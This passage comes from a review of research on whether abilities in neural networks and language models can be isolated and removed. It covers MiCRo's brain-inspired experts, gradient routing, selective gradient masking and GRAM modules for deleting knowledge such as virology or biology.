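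But the rule for Command A+ uses the worst side effect, which an average can hide. Replacing the neurons for social tasks lowered scores by 7.9 points on other social tasks and by an average of 1.99 points on the 37 tasks in the other domains. If all of that side effect fell on the nine physical tasks, they would lose about 8.2 points each, more than the social tasks lost. Nothing suggests that the harm was so uneven, but the average doesn't rule it out.

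Whether a group passes the test also depends on how much of the model the researchers disturb. In Qwen2.5-32B, the one model where they varied this, the ratio was 0.11 for the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, 0.21 for the top 1 per cent and 0.39 for the top 5 per cent. The last ratio would fail even on average. Masking 16 of 128 experts removes an eighth of the router's choices. A group that large may well contain a few highly specialised neurons and many others that serve different abilities.

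The two studies also divide abilities differently. The Command A+ study treats mathematics and code as separate abilities, while the 46-task study places both under formal reasoning and found that they share many important neurons. Given that overlap, one would expect masking the code experts to harm mathematics, as it did. The Command A+ study also treats Arabic and Spanish as separate abilities, while the 46-task study treats language as a single domain and tests it only in English. The Command A+ verdicts never compare a language with a skill, so they do not test the division between language and reasoning that was clearest in the 46-task study.

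A language model could therefore have small sets of neurons that specialise in broad domains, even if its experts do not specialise in those domains. Researchers could check this in Command A+ by using attribution patching to find the neurons most important for each ability and counting how many lie in the same experts.

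## Models trained so that a component can be removed

Researchers can also train a network to be separable by choosing in advance which part should hold an ability and training the network so that the ability ends up only there. Dividing the network into parts is not enough to achieve this, as a much simpler experiment showed and the later results from Command A+ suggest.

### Is it enough to build the modules?

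Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained networks on artificial problems for which they knew the ideal division of labour. In the simplest, each example consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that names one of R rules. The correct answer is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂,

where each rule has its own α and β. A network with R modules could therefore devote one module to each rule. Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models of four kinds, with between 2 and 32 rules:

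- an undivided network
- a modular network in which each module gives an answer and a confidence score, which determines how much its answer counts
- a modular network in which only the rule's label determines how much each answer counts
- a modular network in which the researchers assign one rule to each module

The networks with assigned rules usually performed best, especially when there were many rules. Networks that had to learn how to divide the work among their modules only slightly outperformed the undivided network.

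Two of the study's measures help explain why. Collapse is 1 − R × s, where s is the least-used module's share of the work. Lack of specialisation is 1 − I/log R, where I is the mutual information between rules and modules, or how much the choice of module reveals about the rule. The table gives both values for four equally common rules.

| How four modules divide four rules | Collapse | Lack of specialisation |
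|---|---|---|
| Each module handles one rule | 0 | 0 |
| Every module contributes equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |
| Two modules handle one rule each, one handles two, and one is idle | 1 | 0.25 |

The networks that had to find their own division had both problems, which worsened as the number of rules grew. Choosing the modules from the rule's label alone helped a little. Mittal and colleagues suggested that a penalty for uneven use, like the one in many mixture-of-experts models, might reduce collapse. But the case in the second row of the table would satisfy that penalty perfectly without any specialisation.

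The study used generic training settings, so careful tuning might have narrowed the gap. Still, ordinary training did not produce the ideal division, even though these networks were capable of it.

### Four experts with assigned roles

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) chose how to divide the model themselves. They converted five small pretrained language models into a design called MiCRo, which has four experts in every layer, for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. The language, logic and social experts are modeled on the brain's language, multiple demand and theory of mind networks, respectively. The world expert is modeled on the default mode network, which is active when people recall memories or imagine events.

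Each expert starts as a copy of the whole layer it replaces, and a router sends each token to one expert per layer. Training has three stages:

1. **Train the experts.** The researchers collected 3,055 questions with step-by-step answers, most of them written by OpenAI's o1 model. Another model, GPT-4o, labelled each sentence of the answers with one of the four experts. These labels determine which expert processes each token and learns from it.
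2. **Train the router.** The researchers freeze everything else and train the router on the same examples. It learns to choose whichever experts best predict the next token.
3. **Train everything together.** The whole model learns from 939,000 ordinary examples without expert labels.

In the billion-parameter version, the routing hardly changed during the third stage, although nothing in that stage rewards the model for keeping the experts separate. A labelled set about 0.3 per cent the size of the final training set was enough to establish the separation.

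On new questions, the router sent arithmetic mostly to the logic expert and questions about people mostly to the social expert. The early layers relied on the language expert whatever the subject, although the researchers had not trained them to do so. The researchers also compared the router's choices with people's ratings of 1,000 six-word sentences. The more people rated a sentence as being about someone's mental state, the more the router used the social expert, with a correlation of 0.7.

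Removing MiCRo's logic expert greatly lowered its scores on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Removing the social expert slightly improved those scores, probably because the router had been sending it some tokens that other experts handle better. Removing the language expert substantially lowered scores on nearly every benchmark, though the drop was smaller on MATH, which consists largely of formulas. The language expert is therefore an identifiable component, but engineers cannot remove it without impairing the model's other abilities.

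The researchers also steered the model by keeping only the language expert and one other. With the logic expert, the model worked through an absurd question step by step and wrote Python code, while with the social expert it replied with a reflective question. These are individual examples, so they show that the style can change but not how reliably.

### Tasks that need several experts

The results were more mixed on the broader benchmarks MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects, and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. AlKhamissi and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the subtasks into four groups, one for each expert, and then removed experts one at a time. Performance on some groups depended mainly on the matching expert, while performance on others, particularly in BBH, depended on several.

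One explanation is that a single question can require several abilities. Suppose that, in a puzzle, Tom's sister leaves him ice cream in a hot car at noon, he returns at four, and the model has to predict whether he will be pleased. This requires working out how long the ice cream was in the car, knowing that it melts, and inferring how Tom will feel. If the model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it answers 73 per cent of such puzzles correctly (0.9³). If removing an expert reduces accuracy on its own step to 50 per cent and leaves the other two steps unchanged, the score falls to 41 per cent, whichever of the three experts is removed.

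The three ablations would look identical in the final score, even though each expert does a different job, because that score is what Sternberg calls a composite measure. MiCRo can write out its reasoning, so researchers could score each step separately and check whether removing the social expert harms only the inference about Tom.

The experts may instead duplicate one another's work, which would make them less separable. There is some sign of this in a search for language units that, like *The LLM Language Network*, compared responses to sentences with responses to made-up words. These units were mainly in the language expert in early layers, but mainly in the world expert in later layers. The overlap on BBH could also arise because GPT-4o put some subtasks in the wrong group. Of these possible causes, only duplication would count against a clean division of labour.

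### What MiCRo gained and lost

For comparison, AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same data to train an undivided model and a model with four experts but no assigned roles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two sizes of Meta's Llama model. Minerva Math is a version of the MATH benchmark.

| Model | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MMLU | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, undivided | 36.8 | 4.8 | 29.7 | 30.4 | 25.4 |
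| 1 billion, no assigned roles | 30.5 | 3.7 | 27.1 | 27.4 | 22.2 |
| 1 billion, MiCRo | 34.7 | 4.6 | 31.2 | 29.8 | 25.1 |
| 3 billion, undivided | 58.0 | 14.4 | 48.6 | 44.1 | 41.3 |
| 3 billion, no assigned roles | 51.6 | 12.3 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 37.8 |
| 3 billion, MiCRo | 57.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 42.0 | 39.4 |

The models without assigned roles did worse than the undivided models on all four benchmarks, so here too a modular architecture was not enough. Assigning roles recovered about nine-tenths of the average drop in performance in the smaller model but less than half in the larger one.

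According to the paper's abstract, MiCRo matches or outperforms comparable baselines. That is a fair description of the smaller model, but the larger one scores 3.2 points below the undivided model on MMLU, with standard errors of only 0.4. MiCRo also stores four copies of every layer but uses only one for each token. Removing the least useful expert raised some scores further. On MMLU and BBH, however, the researchers tried the removals and took the best result for each subtask, which alone would raise the average somewhat.

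MiCRo's developers have not tested it on base models with more than 3 billion parameters, and one of their results is a reason not to assume that it will scale. They tried a variant in which the experts share one attention mechanism (the part of a layer that combines information from different tokens), as in most mixture-of-experts models. The experts in this variant specialised as intended in the Llama model with 1 billion parameters but not in the one with 3 billion.

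### Controlling which weights learn from which data

Every MiCRo expert begins as a copy of a layer from the same pretrained model, so deleting the logic expert leaves three others that may still retain much of the original model's arithmetic ability. Such leftover ability is a serious problem for someone who needs to be sure that a model cannot help make a dangerous virus, though it matters little to someone who only wants to change the style of an answer.

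Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling where knowledge goes from the start of training. Normally, each training example can change every weight. The network makes a prediction, and the error passes backwards through it as gradients, which determine how each weight should change. Gradient routing multiplies these signals by a mask that depends on the example:

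routed gradient at v = Σ α × (routed gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v,

where the sum covers every unit u that receives input from unit v. If α is 1, the signal passes as usual, and if it is 0, nothing before that connection can learn through it. The prediction itself doesn't change.

The table shows one training step with invented numbers. Block A is meant to hold general knowledge, and block B is meant to hold knowledge of viruses. Each block has a single weight.

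| | Block A | Block B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the step | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Change suggested by a recipe | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Change suggested by an article on viruses | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| Weight after an ordinary step | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Weight after a routed step | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Weight after deleting block B | 0.53 | 0 |

In the routed step, the recipe changes only block A and the article changes only block B, so deleting block B removes everything the article contributed. After an ordinary step, deleting block B would have left 0.02 of the article's contribution in block A.

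Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstructs the images from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the second half. They then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

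They also trained a small agent that could move towards two kinds of square in a grid, diamonds and ghosts. They routed the two behaviours to different modules and could then steer the agent towards diamonds by removing the ghost module, even when they had labelled only 1 per cent of the training data. This is a toy environment, but researchers have rarely trained something like a goal to be removable.

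### Why not simply leave the data out?

Deleting labelled dangerous documents before training would be simpler than routing, but Cloud and colleagues argue that labels are always incomplete and that routing can also capture related material nobody labelled, an effect they call absorption. In a language model with 303 million parameters, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in the model's internal state. After training, that number was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

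Absorption probably occurs because a block that has begun to specialise in a subject is already active when more text on that subject arrives, so it receives much of the update. In a test on children's stories, the researchers tried to remove the ability to predict stories about forests and trees. When they had labelled only some of these stories, routing removed the ability more thoroughly than filtering the labelled stories out of the training data.

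But restricting updates does not stop block A from relying on block B, because both still contribute to every prediction. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes an experiment with a similar method that routed frequently repeated passages to one set of neurons and all other text to another. The network performed worse than an ordinary one even before any neurons were removed. As training continued, deleting the neurons for repeated passages increasingly harmed predictions of other text.

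### Removing Spanish and biology

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) changed the method, which should make the general weights less dependent on the removable ones. Their version, selective gradient masking, also switches off the removable weights whenever the model trains on text labelled as ordinary, so the general weights have to learn to work without them.

| Training text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn |
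|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | All | Removable only |
| Labelled as ordinary | General only | General only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The researchers first trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer for Spanish. They then hid some of the Spanish labels. Whenever any labels were missing, deleting the reserved weights removed Spanish more thoroughly than filtering did. It also left the model worse at English than filtering did. Some of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the general weights, but the leakage shrank as the model grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

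Next they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its biology component. At any given level of general performance, the model performed worse on biology than one trained without the biology articles. Training took about 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general performance.

To test whether the knowledge was really gone, the researchers retrained the finished models on biology and measured how much text each needed to match an ordinary model.

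| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed to relearn it (tokens) |
|---|---|
| RMU, which disrupts a finished model's representations of the subject | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |

RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge, so a little training brought it back. After selective gradient masking, the model had to learn biology almost from scratch. It could still do so, which means deletion doesn't stop someone who has the model's weights and enough biology text from restoring the knowledge.

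### Several removable modules in one model

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small group of neurons to every layer for each restricted subject. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. A company could then give a vetted virology laboratory a version with the virology module and everyone else a version without it.

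The researchers who tested GRAM compared each model's knowledge with that of an ordinary model trained on all the data. A score of 0.5 on a subject means that the model predicts text on that subject as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training. By this measure, deleting modules worked nearly as well as training separate models on filtered data, and the removed knowledge was similarly hard to restore. Producing the five versions they compared took five training runs with filtering and one with GRAM.

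With all four GRAM modules switched on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone. LoRA, which trains small sets of additional weights on top of a filtered model, matched GRAM when one set was active, but combining all four sets made it worse on every subject. Four GRAM modules therefore provide 16 usable versions of a model, if the untested combinations work as well as the tested ones.

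The results held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Compared with ordinary models of the same size, larger models lost more virology knowledge than smaller ones when the module was removed, but they still retained more in absolute terms. The relative loss is therefore little reassurance to a developer concerned about a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to guide a novice through a laboratory procedure.

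### The costs of training for separation

All these methods need labels, and good labels are hard to get. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that finds 98 per cent of hazardous biology documents, but more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. With routing, those harmless documents would train mainly the removable module, and the general model would lose what they contain. GRAM outperformed filtering when half the data had no labels, but Roland and colleagues had removed those labels at random. Real classifiers are more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as dangerous information in an unusual format, and the researchers list this as an open question.

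Researchers also have to choose the division before training. AlKhamissi told EPFL, the Swiss university where he works, that the team had picked "four brain regions that neuroscientists know well". Familiarity is a sensible reason to start with those regions, but a language model's abilities may not divide naturally along the same lines. MiCRo's training examples assign physics problems to the logic expert and everyday physical common sense to the world expert, but Han and colleagues found that physical reasoning formed its own group in models not trained to separate it. A poor division could force the model to split one ability between two experts or learn it twice.

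Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, acknowledges that certain dangerous capabilities might be so closely tied to general knowledge that neither routing nor filtering can separate them. A capable model might also use the chemistry and general biology it retains to work out some of the missing knowledge.

The entanglement problem is likely to be worse for processes such as planning. A classifier can recognise documents in Spanish or about virology, but nearly any document might help a model learn to plan, and a document about planning a wedding also teaches it about weddings. The experiments with routing in language models have removed particular subjects. MiCRo's logic expert is closer to a general process, but its training examples were mostly mathematics, physics and formal logic, so removing it may show only that the model needs it for those subjects.

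The largest GRAM model has 5 billion parameters, compared with 218 billion in Command A+. Anthropic has not applied the method to any of its Claude models, and the experiments measured how well GRAM predicts text, not how well it carries out tasks. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. That training could affect separation as well as usefulness, because it changes the general weights and could store in them some of the knowledge meant for the modules.
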